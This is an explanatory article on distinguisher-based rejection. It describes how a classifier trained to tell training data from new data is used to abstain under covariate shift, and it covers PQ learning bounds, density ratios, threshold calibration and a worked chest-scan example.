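# Distinguisher-based rejection: abstaining on inputs that a classifier can tell apart from the training data

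## What is distinguisher-based rejection, and what problem does it address?

Distinguisher-based rejection is a machine learning technique for choosing the inputs on which a trained classifier should give no answer. It is used when the classifier has to work on data that differs from its training data. For example, a hospital might train a classifier to label lung scans normal or abnormal, using only scans made before 2019. When scans of COVID-19 patients arrive in 2020, the classifier still labels every scan, and it may label a diseased lung normal because its training data contained no examples of the disease. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) used this case to motivate the theory behind the technique.

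The hospital trains a second classifier, the distinguisher, to tell whether a scan came from the old training scans or the new, unlabeled ones. For each scan, the distinguisher estimates the probability that it came from the new collection. If that probability is high, the hospital withholds the original system's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer.

Nobody has to label a single new scan for this, and the original system stays as it was.

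The evidence is mixed on how much COVID-19 impaired classifiers trained before it appeared. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, trained a classifier to label chest X-rays normal or abnormal, using Indian scans from 2010 to 2018, and tested it on patients from two Chicago hospitals in March 2020. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one (the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 on new Indian scans but only 0.68 and 0.65 for identifying the COVID-19 patients. However, between a quarter and a third of the COVID-negative scans showed some other abnormality, which the classifier was right to flag. When scored on abnormality of any kind, it reached 0.86 at both hospitals. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection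 experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed 239,235 chest X-rays at an Ontario hospital system through the arrival of the pandemic. Their classifier's AUC hardly changed, although a statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected a change in the scans. Inputs can therefore change detectably without much change in accuracy, which matters a good deal for a method that uses only the inputs.

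Sometimes the change is deliberate. Spammers keep producing new variants of explicit images to get them past filters, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the alterations are often crude, such as a large colored rectangle laid over the picture. Much research on adversarial inputs assumes alterations too small for a person to notice, and defenses built on that assumption offer little protection against such obvious ones.

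### The terms

The *source* P is the distribution from which the labeled training inputs are drawn. The *target* Q is the distribution (or the given batch) of unlabeled inputs to be classified. The *true labeling rule* f gives each input its correct label, and the *predictor* h is the classifier trained on labeled source data to approximate f.

When P and Q differ but f stays the same, statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, treat it as the simplest version of the problem of transferring a classifier from one domain to another. The basic theory of distinguisher-based rejection assumes covariate shift throughout. This assumption is reasonable for explicit images. Goldwasser and colleagues note that under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself,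 so its label stays the same no matter who sends it or when. If the law changes, f changes, and unlabeled images may not reveal the change.

A *selective classifier* is a predictor h together with a set S of inputs on which it answers. Outside S it abstains, or *rejects* the input. Two numbers describe how well it does:

source rejection rate = Pr[ x ∉ S ], for x drawn from P

target error = Pr[ x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ], for x drawn from Q

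Unusually, the two rates are defined over different distributions. The standard account, given for instance in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), defines both the share of inputs answered and the risk of error over the same distribution.

Target error is also a fraction of all target inputs, including the rejected ones. Experimenters more often report the *error among accepted inputs*, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the selective error rate. The two can differ greatly. If a selective classifier answers on a tenth of the target inputs and gets half of those answers wrong, its target error is 5%, but its error among accepted inputs is 50%.

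The *VC dimension* d, which recurs in the guarantees, measures the richness of a class of classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier labels the points inside some interval on a line positive and all other points negative. These classifiers can produce all four labelings of two points, but with three points they cannot label the outer two positive and the middle one negative, so d = 2. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, n labeled examples reduce the error to roughly d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

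An *empirical risk minimizer*, or ERM, is a procedure that takes a labeled sample and returns the classifier in a given class that makes the fewest errors on it. Theorists often build algorithms that assume access to an ERM, but the minimization is computationally intractable (NP-hard) even for some very simple classes.

### Why abstention and a look at the test inputs are both necessary

Suppose the source puts all its weight on a single point. However many labeled examples the learner collects, it learns only the label of that point. Now let the target put all its weight on another point. In any reasonably rich class, some rules that fit the training data perfectly label the new point positive, and others label it negative. A predictor that has to answer will therefore be wrong on the whole target under some of these rules. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, make the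 same observation about machines that imitate an expert's actions. They note that even unlimited demonstrations from one environment cannot determine what the expert would do in states that never occur there. A predictor that can abstain avoids the error by abstaining on the new point, and it still answers on every source input because the source never produces that point.

Abstaining is of little use, though, if the learner fixes S before it sees any test inputs. Suppose a predictor is right on 99.9% of source inputs. An adversary can search for an image that the predictor accepts and mislabels, then fill half the test set with copies of it, which raises the target error to at least 50%. Rejecting inputs when the predictor is unsure gives no protection if it is sure of this one. A similar problem can arise without an adversary. When a new disease appears, many scans that resemble one another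 arrive together, and each may look unremarkable on its own.

In 1988, Rivest and Sloan asked for a learner that rejects every input it might misclassify, so that it makes no errors, yet rejects few inputs overall. Kivinen showed two years later that meeting these requirements takes exponentially many examples, even for learning rectangles under a uniform distribution when the source and target distributions are identical.

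The problem is much easier for a learner that sees the unlabeled test inputs, because the repeated image makes up half of the test set and almost none of the training set. A distinguisher can give the image a high score, and the learner can reject it while abstaining on almost no source inputs. This does not depend on whether the predictor classified the image correctly.

Learning an interval on the line shows how the test inputs help. If some training points are positive, the true interval begins somewhere in the gap between the leftmost positive point and its negative neighbor, and ends in the corresponding gap on the right. Rejecting both gaps guarantees zero errors, and the test inputs are not needed. If every training point is negative, the interval, if there is one, could lie in any gap between neighboring training points, and rejecting all the gaps would mean rejecting nearly everything.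 Goldwasser and colleagues instead reject only the gaps that hold more than k test points, and predict negative elsewhere. A true interval in an accepted gap can cover at most k test points, so the learner makes at most k errors wherever the interval lies.

Methods that use the unlabeled test inputs before making predictions on them are called *transductive*. They suit work that comes in batches, such as a day's scans. They can also help after decisions have been made. For example, an image filter that has to decide immediately can still run a nightly check, and an operator can remove the images it flags. It often makes sense to label a sample of the test inputs instead, but this isn't always possible. An online platform's privacy rules may let it label public messages but bar anyone from reading private ones.

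### Why the theory limits rejection on the source

A hospital cares about how many of the scans it receives now are rejected, but no method can guarantee both few rejections and few errors on these target inputs. In the single-point example, a learner must reject every target input to avoid errors. Some limit on rejection is still needed, because a learner that rejects everything makes no errors. The limit can instead apply to source inputs, which are of the kind seen in training. There is some reason to trust the predictor on these inputs, and no good reason to reject many of them. The source rejection rate is also easy to estimate from source inputs held back from training.

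A limit on source rejection does carry over to the target, to the extent that the two distributions overlap. The *total variation distance* TV(P, Q) measures from 0 to 1 how little they do: it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

target rejection rate ≤ source rejection rate + TV(P, Q).

One can prove this by drawing an input from Q in two steps, first drawing one from P and then replacing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the selective classifier rejects the result, either it would have rejected the original source input or the input was replaced, and the two terms on the right of the bound cover these cases. With a source rejection rate of 2% and a distance of 0.3, the classifier rejects at most 32% of target inputs. The two rejection rates are equal if source and target are the same, but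 the bound gives no information once they have no overlap, because the distance is then 1 and the classifier could reject every target input.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the training images cover 100 species of mushroom in equal numbers, and the test images cover ten species in equal numbers, nine of them familiar and one new. The distance between the two distributions is 0.91, mostly because the nine familiar species are ten times as common in the test set as in training. The bound therefore allows a classifier that rejects nothing from the training distribution to reject 91% of the test images, but such a classifier can reject only the new species, which makes up 10% of them.

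A companion bound handles this case better. It uses the *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as likely an input is under the target as under the source. For any number Λ, rejected inputs with a density ratio of at most Λ make up a share of the target no larger than Λ times the source rejection rate, because their total probability under Q is at most Λ times their total probability under P. If the source rejection rate is 1%, then rejected inputs that are up to five times as likely under the target make up at most 5% of it. For the mushrooms, with Λ = 10 and no source rejections, the bound rules out any rejection of the familiar species.

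### From Chow's reject option to PQ learning

Classifiers that can decline to answer go back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and Chow's rule dates from 1970. In the two-class version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier rejects an input whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the loss for rejecting. At c = 0.2, it answers only when one label has a probability above 0.8. The analysis assumes that these probabilities are known, but in real problems they usually are not, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes.

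Chow's rule rejects inputs whose label is uncertain even to someone who knows the distribution well. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and contrasts it with novelty rejection, which applies to inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. Distinguisher-based rejection is a form of novelty rejection. In the survey's terms, the distinguisher is also a separated rejector, a filter that works independently of the predictor and can therefore be used with any predictor.

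Research on covariate shift long developed separately from research on abstention. It generally required an answer on every input, and so it needed assumptions, typically that the density ratio is bounded by a constant, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) recount in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. In 2020, Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Montasser combined the two lines of research. They allowed abstention, gave the learner unlabeled test inputs, and dropped all assumptions about how P and Q relate.

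Their definition of *PQ learning* runs as follows. The learner receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q, and returns a predictor h and a set S. It PQ-learns a class C of classifiers if, for every P, every Q and every true labeling rule f in C,

source rejection rate + target error ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerance, and δ allows for an unlucky sample. The running time and the number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

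Later authors have adjusted the details. Kalai and Kanade require each of the two rates to be below ε separately, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues set a separate limit for rejection. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts PQ learning with a coarser model in which the learner must accept or reject the whole test set. Goel, Pei and Wang extend the idea to sequences of decisions, where abstaining means stopping partway.

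The 2020 paper gives two algorithms that meet versions of this standard, given a suitable ERM: Rejectron, which uses the training labels, and URejectron, which chooses S without them, over several rounds. In their experiments on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues ran only a one-round version of URejectron. This version is the plain distinguisher, which trains a single classifier to tell source from target and rejects whatever it confidently assigns to the target. It was enough for the letters, and they suggest that it may be adequate in some applications, but their guarantees require the full algorithms.

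## How is the distinguisher trained and its score turned into a decision?

A hospital that wanted to use the plain distinguisher on a month of new scans could proceed as follows.

1. Collect source inputs and target inputs, leaving out the diagnoses.
2. Set some of the source inputs aside for choosing the threshold.
3. Pool the remaining source inputs with the target inputs, and label each one by its origin: 0 for source, 1 for target.
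4. Train a classifier on the pool to predict these labels. It has to output a probability, because a bare yes or no leaves nothing to threshold. Its output for an input x is the distinguisher score s(x).
5. Score each target input with a distinguisher that did not train on that input.
6. Choose a threshold. Keep the predictor's answer if the score is at or below it, and withhold the answer if the score is above it.

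Statisticians have long estimated density ratios by pooling two samples and labeling each point by its origin, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists much the same steps for that purpose. Many kinds of classifier work. Goldwasser and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network. Their distinguisher estimated the probability that an input came from the source, so they rejected inputs with low scores, but the rule is otherwise the same.

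Skipping step 5 can make the method fail, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training inputs. It may then give a target input a score near 1 merely because that input was labeled 1 in training. The hospital would reject the whole month of scans, including those that look exactly like the old ones. The usual remedy is *cross-fitting*. The hospital splits both collections into, say, five parts, trains a distinguisher on four parts of each, scores the remaining part, and repeats this until every input has a score. This takes five training runs instead of one. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) estimates density ratios with cross-fitting.

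### From the score to the density ratio

Suppose the pool contains n_source source inputs and n_target target inputs. An input x then turns up from the source in proportion to n_source·P(x), and from the target in proportion to n_target·Q(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the target is

s(x) = n_target·Q(x) / (n_target·Q(x) + n_source·P(x)).

Dividing s by 1 − s cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, n_target·Q(x) / (n_source·P(x)). Moving the sample sizes to the other side gives the density ratio:

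Q(x)/P(x) = (n_source/n_target) · s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derive the same formula to estimate a predictor's error on an unlabeled target domain.

The formula is exact for the ideal score. How close training gets to that score depends partly on the loss it minimizes. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −log s for a target input and −log(1 − s) for a source input. If a share η of the pooled inputs at x come from the target, the average loss at x is −η log s − (1 − η) log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = η. With enough data and a rich enough class of classifiers, the score therefore approaches the true probability.

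Other losses do not have this property. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) compares cross-entropy with the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize. The ideal classifier under the hinge loss outputs only a sign, which shows whether the density ratio is above or below one fixed level, so it cannot rank the inputs and there is no threshold to adjust.

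### A worked example

Suppose the hospital receives four kinds of scan in these made-up proportions. The ideal scores assume the pool contains equal numbers of source and target scans.

| Kind of scan | Share of source (P) | Share of target (Q) | Density ratio | Ideal score | Predictor's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 1% |
| Old scarring | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 2% |
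| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.345 | 3% |
| Viral pneumonia | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.976 | 50% |

The predictor errs on 2.2% of scans from the source, so a hospital that tested it on old data would have had little reason to worry. It errs on 21% of scans from the target, and viral pneumonia accounts for 20 of those 21 percentage points.

With a threshold of 0.9, the hospital rejects the viral pneumonia scans and no others, so it abstains on 1% of the source and 40% of the target. Errors on the target fall from 21% to 1.0% of all scans, which is 1.0/60, or 1.7%, of the accepted scans. The distinguisher has no access to the last column of the table.

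The drawback is that half of the answers withheld from the hospital would have been correct. The 40% rejection rate is exactly the maximum allowed by the bound from total variation distance, which adds the distance of 0.39 to the 1% source rejection rate. The result also depends on the coincidence that the predictor handled the newly common kind of scan badly, and the procedure doesn't check for that. Lowering the threshold below 0.4 would start to reject familiar scans as well, for a much smaller gain.

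The effect of a score threshold depends on the sample sizes. If the hospital pools 10,000 old scans with 1,000 new ones, the pool contains about 100 old and 400 new scans of viral pneumonia. Their ideal score drops to 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 now rejects nothing, although the density ratio is still 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. A threshold of 0.9 on equal samples corresponds to a density ratio of 9. With ten old scans for every new one, the same ratio corresponds to a score of 0.47. It is safer to fix the ratio, or to set the threshold by the calibration described below. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* points out that oversampling or undersampling either group during training also leaves the ratio unchanged, provided that the formula uses the proportions in the pool.

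### Why rank inputs by the density ratio?

Ranking the hospital's scans by density ratio rejects as much of the target as possible for a given source rejection rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on choosing between two statistical hypotheses. Other rankings, such as by distance from the nearest old scan, can't do better.

The proof is short. Let R be the set of inputs whose density ratio is above c, and let R′ be any other set that rejects no more of the source. Moving from R to R′ drops some inputs with ratios above c and adds some with ratios of at most c. The added inputs have no more source probability than the dropped ones, so

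Q(added) ≤ c·P(added) ≤ c·P(dropped) ≤ Q(dropped).

R′ therefore rejects no more of the target than R does. In the example, a hospital that rejects 1% of the source can reject 40% of the target if it rejects viral pneumonia cases, but only 0.6% if it rejects clear lungs.

The ideal score rises with the density ratio, so setting a threshold on the score is equivalent to setting one on the ratio. Marandon and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for batches that mix ordinary and novel inputs, showing that any strictly increasing function of the density ratio finds the most novelties for a given rate of false alarms. A distinguisher can therefore output badly distorted probabilities without making detection worse, as long as it ranks the inputs correctly.

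The lemma optimizes how much of the target is rejected, so a scan the predictor gets wrong counts the same as one it gets right.

### Setting the threshold with held-out source inputs

In the example, P and Q are known, so it is easy to see where a threshold should go. A real hospital has only its samples, so it sets the threshold using the source inputs from step 2. Suppose there are 999 of them and no distinguisher has trained on them. The hospital scores them all and rejects any new input that scores above the 10th largest of those scores.

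Now take a fresh source input. Its score and the 999 held-out scores all arise in the same way, so the fresh score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (assuming no ties). The hospital rejects the input only if it lands in the top ten. The expected source rejection rate is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, with ℓ held-out inputs, one computes

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores larger than s(x)) / (ℓ + 1)

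and rejects x if p(x) is at most the desired rate.

This argument has the strength of making no assumption about the target and not requiring a good distinguisher, but its guarantee is limited. Calibration only limits how much of the source is rejected, so any reduction in target error has to come from the distinguisher. A distinguisher that assigns scores at random passes the calibration perfectly, rejects about 1% of the source and 1% of the target, and leaves the target error in the example at 20.8%.

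The 1% is also an average over possible held-out samples. With 999 held-out inputs, the true source rejection rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 99, the hospital would reject any input that scores above the largest held-out score. The expected rate is again 1%, but the true rate can reach 3% or more, and the hospital cannot aim for any rate between zero and 1%.

If the distinguisher was trained on the ordinary scans in the target batch with the label 1, it may score them higher than the held-out source scans, and the hospital will then reject too many ordinary scans. Cross-fitting avoids this, as long as the hospital compares each score only with held-out scores from the same distinguisher.

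Marandon and colleagues instead solve the problem by putting the held-out source inputs into the target class for training, so that the classifier treats them exactly as it treats the ordinary inputs in the batch. This adds source inputs to the target class, which weakens the contrast. If the hospital adds as many held-out scans as there are target scans, the ratio for viral pneumonia falls from 40 to 20.5. But the threshold depends only on the order of the inputs, which stays the same.

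Their method, AdaDetect, also sets the threshold with a different aim. Instead of limiting the share of source inputs that it rejects, it limits the share of its rejections that are false alarms, meaning ordinary inputs from the source distribution. In one illustration, the source sample contains handwritten 4s, the batch contains 4s and 9s, and a false alarm is a rejected 4. For a batch of m inputs and a threshold t, the estimated share of false alarms is

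m/(ℓ + 1) × (1 + number of held-out scores at or above t) / (number of batch scores at or above t).

Suppose 400 of 1,000 new scans score above the threshold, along with 9 of 999 held-out scans. The estimated share of false alarms among the flagged scans is (9 + 1)/400, or 2.5%. AdaDetect uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within a chosen limit. Marandon and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms also stays within the limit, whichever classifier produces the scores. They recommend holding out as many source inputs as there are inputs in the batch, if the source sample is large enough.

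A hospital whose doctors must read every rejected scan might prefer this rule because it limits the share of their time spent on ordinary scans, though not the time spent on novel scans where the predictor was right.

### When the estimated ratio fails

The formula for the density ratio divides by 1 − s, which is close to zero for the inputs that matter most here. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) show in *KMM-CP* how much a small error in the score can then distort the ratio. If the true score is 1 − δ and the estimated score is 1 − δ², for some small δ, the score is off by less than δ, but the ratio goes from about 1/δ to about 1/δ². With δ = 0.01, the classifier outputs 0.9999 instead of 0.99, and the estimated ratio is 9,999 instead of 99.

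Errors like this are harmful when the ratio is used as a weight. *Importance weighting*, the most common use of density ratios, weights each source input by its ratio so that the weighted source sample resembles the target. Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on five datasets of drug-like molecules, using the 15% of molecules that differed most from the rest as the target. Their predictors output sets of labels that were supposed to contain the true label with a chosen frequency between 50% and 90%. They measured failure by the average gap between the chosen frequency and the actual one.

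Weights from a logistic-regression distinguisher reduced this gap from 41 percentage points to 7 on a toxicity dataset. They barely reduced it on a dataset about the blood–brain barrier (42 points to 40) and increased it on one about activity against HIV (19 points to 30). The method that Laghuvarapu and colleagues propose caps every weight at 30 and leaves out about half of the target molecules, mainly those with little support in the source. It reduced the gap on the HIV data to about 1 point. The comparison somewhat favors this method, since its gap is measured only on the molecules it keeps. Still, a method designed for weighting did best once it could also reject molecules.

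Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, point out that the density ratio is unbounded even for two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. Their error bounds for estimators based on the logistic loss require that very large ratios be rare under the source, and that ratios very close to zero also be rare. In some of their simulations, a predictor trained on the source without weighting beat the weighted versions, even when the weights used the true ratio.

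Sample sizes also cause problems, although the factor n_source/n_target corrects for them exactly in theory. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that numerical work by Awaya and colleagues found severe bias in classifier-based ratios when the two samples differed in size or overlapped poorly. The survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, separates poor overlap into two cases. In the first, the overlap is thin, and the ratio exists but has no upper limit. In the second, the target contains inputs that the source can never produce, so there is no ratio to estimate and more data will not help.

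Researchers who need the ratio itself therefore check it before relying on it. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) lists several checks, including weighting the reference sample by the learned ratio to see whether it then matches the other sample, and training several classifiers to see whether they agree.

### Why a threshold suffers less than a weight

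Whether an input is rejected depends only on whether its score is above the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 rejects viral pneumonia whether the distinguisher scores it 0.92, 0.976 or 0.999, even though the corresponding density ratios are 11.5, 40 and 999.

The hospital could use these ratios as weights to estimate its target error from labeled source scans. The three familiar kinds of scan contribute 1% to the estimate, and viral pneumonia contributes 0.01 × 0.5 times its weight. The true weight of 40 gives the correct estimate of 21%, but a weight of 11.5 gives 6.8% and a weight of 999 gives about 500%. Even with the true weights, 1,000 weighted source scans carry only about as much information as 61 unweighted ones, by the usual measure of effective sample size, because so much depends on the 1% of source scans that show viral pneumonia.

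Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, stabilize weights in a way that helps to explain the difference. They first estimate a *relative density ratio*, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target. If the mixture contains equal parts of each, this ratio is

Q(x) / (½P(x) + ½Q(x)),

and it can never exceed 2. It is also exactly twice the ideal distinguisher score for equal samples. Liu and colleagues then cap their estimate and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio, because they need weights. A hospital that only wants to reject can stop before the conversion. If the target contains inputs that the source never produces, weighting breaks down altogether, whereas rejection has its easiest case: the ideal score of those inputs is 1.

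Shi and colleagues observe that when a score is compared with a hard threshold, an estimation error can change the decision on an input only if the error is at least as large as the distance between the true score and the threshold. In the example, the gap between 0.40 and 0.976 leaves plenty of room for error. If the hospital instead set its threshold among the familiar scans, whose ideal scores lie between 0.345 and 0.40, an error of 0.03 could determine which of them it rejects. Thresholding does not protect against large errors, which can occur when the distinguisher is too weak to detect a difference or so flexible that it finds differences that do not exist.

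You et al. make the weights more stable by training the distinguisher on features the predictor has learned instead of raw inputs. Their predictor learns features that make source and target look alike, which shrinks the extreme ratios. This would probably make rejection worse, because the predictor's training removes the differences that the distinguisher needs.

### Running it batch by batch

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of training and test inputs needed by any learner facing an adversary who picks the test inputs. For some classes of VC dimension d, keeping the sum of error and rejection below ε takes on the order of d/ε² inputs of each kind, and extra inputs of one kind do not make up for a shortage of the other. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,000 of each, up to a constant factor.

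Small batches also give the distinguisher few examples of what is new. If a new disease appears in 2 of today's 50 scans, the distinguisher has to learn to recognize it from those two. The hospital can pool a month of scans instead, but during that month the predictor either gives no answers or gives them unchecked.

The hospital can keep using one distinguisher on new scans as long as the target stays the same, so PQ learning measures error on future inputs from Q. When the target changes, the distinguisher needs retraining, because one trained to recognize viral pneumonia may give a low score to the next unfamiliar kind of scan. The hospital can reuse the same held-out source scans for every batch if it keeps them out of the training pool.

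Retraining makes a scan's score depend on how common similar scans are in the current batch, so the hospital may accept a scan one month and reject an identical one the next. Suppose viral pneumonia falls from 40% of new scans to 2%. Its density ratio falls to 2 and its ideal score to 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the hospital accepts these scans. The predictor still misreads half of them, and a patient might reasonably object. But they now add only one percentage point to the target error, which is the quantity the method aims to limit.

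Running the distinguisher late can still help a hospital, because a group of unusual scans may reveal a new disease.

One run of a PQ learner can serve several targets, such as k hospitals that get the same predictor from one company. Goldwasser and colleagues draw a blended sample with equal parts from the source and each of the k targets, treat the blend as a single target, and run the learner with tolerance ε/(k + 1). The error on the blend is the average of the errors on its k + 1 parts. Multiplying by k + 1 shows that the source rejection rate, the error on the source and the errors on all k targets add up to at most ε. The blend includes the source so that the guarantee also covers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

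The plain distinguisher can use the same construction, though without the guarantee, but blending dilutes changes that occur at only one hospital. Suppose nine hospitals share a predictor and only one has the viral pneumonia outbreak in the table, while scans at the other eight still follow the source distribution. In the blend, the density ratio of viral pneumonia falls from 40 to 4.9 and its ideal score from 0.976 to 0.83, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 would miss the outbreak. A threshold calibrated on held-out source scans could still catch it, because viral pneumonia would still have the highest ideal score of the four kinds.

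## How much source rejection does lower target error cost?

The trade-off is easiest to work out for a hospital that knows P and Q exactly. It can calculate every scan's density ratio and reject those above some limit Λ. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this ideal rule to motivate their algorithms, and its source rejection rate and target error rate both have simple bounds.

A rejected scan has Q(x) > Λ·P(x), which means that P(x) < Q(x)/Λ. Adding this up over all the rejected scans gives

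source rejection rate ≤ target rejection rate / Λ ≤ 1/Λ.

An accepted scan has Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x). Adding this up over the accepted scans that the predictor gets wrong gives

target error ≤ Λ × source error,

where the source error is the predictor's error rate on inputs from P.

If e is the source error, source rejection is at most 1/Λ and target error is at most Λe, so raising Λ lowers the first limit and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at Λ = 1/√e, where both limits equal √e. For a predictor with a source error of 1%, this gives Λ = 10, which guarantees at most 10% source rejection and at most 10% target error. To get both limits down to 5%, the hospital would need a predictor with a source error of 0.25%.

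Some distributions come close to this worst case. Suppose the predictor gets every scan of one kind wrong, and these scans make up 1% of the source and 10% of the target. The scans in the other 90% of the target make up just under 9% of the source. With Λ = 10, the rule accepts the scans that the predictor gets wrong and rejects the rest of the target, so the target error is 10% and the source rejection rate is almost 9%.

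In the running example, the hospital's predictor has a source error of 2.2%, so the best Λ is just under 7 and the two limits are about 15% each. The actual rates at that Λ are much lower, at 1% each, because the rule rejects only viral pneumonia.

The bound on source rejection also holds when rejecting regions of inputs, whose shares of the source and target are easier to estimate than the probabilities of single points. Klivans and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and reject any region whose share of the source is at most ε times its share of the target. Since the target shares add up to at most 1, the rejected source shares add up to at most ε.

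### Lowering the threshold in the hospital example

The table follows the four kinds of scan as the threshold on the ideal score comes down.

| Threshold | Kinds rejected | Source rejection | Target rejection | Target error | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0% | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.9 | Viral pneumonia | 1% | 40% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.39 | Also old scarring | 31% | 60% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
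| 0.36 | Also clear lungs | 81% | 90% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.39 raises source rejection from 1% to 31%, while target error falls only from 1.0% to 0.6%. The hospital withholds answers on another 20% of its new scans, and 98% of those answers would have been correct. At 0.36, error among accepted scans rises because the only scans still accepted are bacterial pneumonia, which the predictor gets wrong most often of the three familiar kinds.

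Rejecting one kind of scan lowers target error by its share of the target times the predictor's error rate on it, and raises source rejection by its share of the source. Each point of source rejection therefore lowers target error by the density ratio (target share divided by source share) times the error rate. This is 40 × 0.5, or 20 points, for viral pneumonia and 0.67 × 0.02, or 0.013 points, for old scarring.

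An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the target error removed per unit of added source rejection cannot exceed the density ratio. Rejecting inputs with a ratio below 1 therefore raises source rejection by more than it lowers target error. When the source and target samples are the same size, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a score of 0.5, so a hospital that weights the two rates equally has no reason to set its threshold below 0.5.

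### What can be guaranteed when P and Q are unknown

Real hospitals have only samples, from which they may learn almost nothing about the density ratio. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with N possible inputs. Either P and Q are both uniform over all N, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere, or P is uniform over a random half of them and Q over the other half, so the ratio is zero or infinite. A learner with far fewer than √N examples will probably see no input twice, and then it can't tell the two cases apart. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, N is 2¹⁰⁰, so telling them apart would take around 2⁵⁰ images, or a thousand trillion.

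Guarantees are still possible if the true labeling rule belongs to a class of limited richness, because the learner then only has to worry about inputs on which classifiers in that class could differ. Given n labeled source inputs, n unlabeled target inputs and a tolerance ε, Rejectron achieves

target error ≤ 2ε, with source rejection of order d/(nε),

up to logarithmic factors. It does this by rejecting inputs on which the predictor disagrees with other classifiers that fit the training labels.

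This is essentially the same trade-off as in the ideal case. The ideal limits, 1/Λ and Λe, multiply to the source error e. Rejectron's limits multiply to about d/n, which is the source error that ordinary learning achieves with n examples. Not knowing P and Q therefore increases this product only by constant and logarithmic factors. However, the guarantee on target error holds only when ε is at least about √(d/n). The hospital can accept more target error in exchange for less source rejection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that more source rejection would bring target error below that level.

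At the balanced setting, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the source rejection rate is at most ε* and the target error at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.29 at n = 10,000 and 0.034 at n = 1,000,000. The last column of the table gives a standard error bound for a predictor that never abstains when source and target are the same.

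| n | Source rejection at most | Target error at most | Error without shift at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.04% |

With 10,000 examples, the guaranteed upper bound on target error is above 50%. Using 100 times as many examples lowers the bounds under shift by a factor of about 8 and the bound without shift by about 70.

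The limits are somewhat lower if the hospital cares only about the current batch and not about future scans from Q. The limit on errors in the batch is then 17% at n = 10,000 and 2% at n = 1,000,000, and the same limits apply to rejections in a fresh sample of ordinary scans.

### Why no learner can avoid the square root

Goldwasser and colleagues construct a problem on which no learner can improve on Rejectron's √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor.

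Let the inputs be whole numbers, and let each classifier in the class label exactly eight numbers positive, so d = 8. The source is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 80,000, and the target is uniform over those from 1 to 800. The eight positives are chosen at random from the 800. A training sample of 10,000 contains, on average, fewer than an eighth of the 800 target numbers, which leaves about 700 unlabeled, including about seven of the positives.

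Nothing sets those seven apart, so the learner may as well treat all 700 unlabeled numbers alike. It has three options:

- Rejecting them costs 700/80,000, or 0.9%, in source rejection.
- Labeling them negative costs 7/800, or 0.9%, in target error.
- Labeling them positive gives the wrong answer on most of the target.

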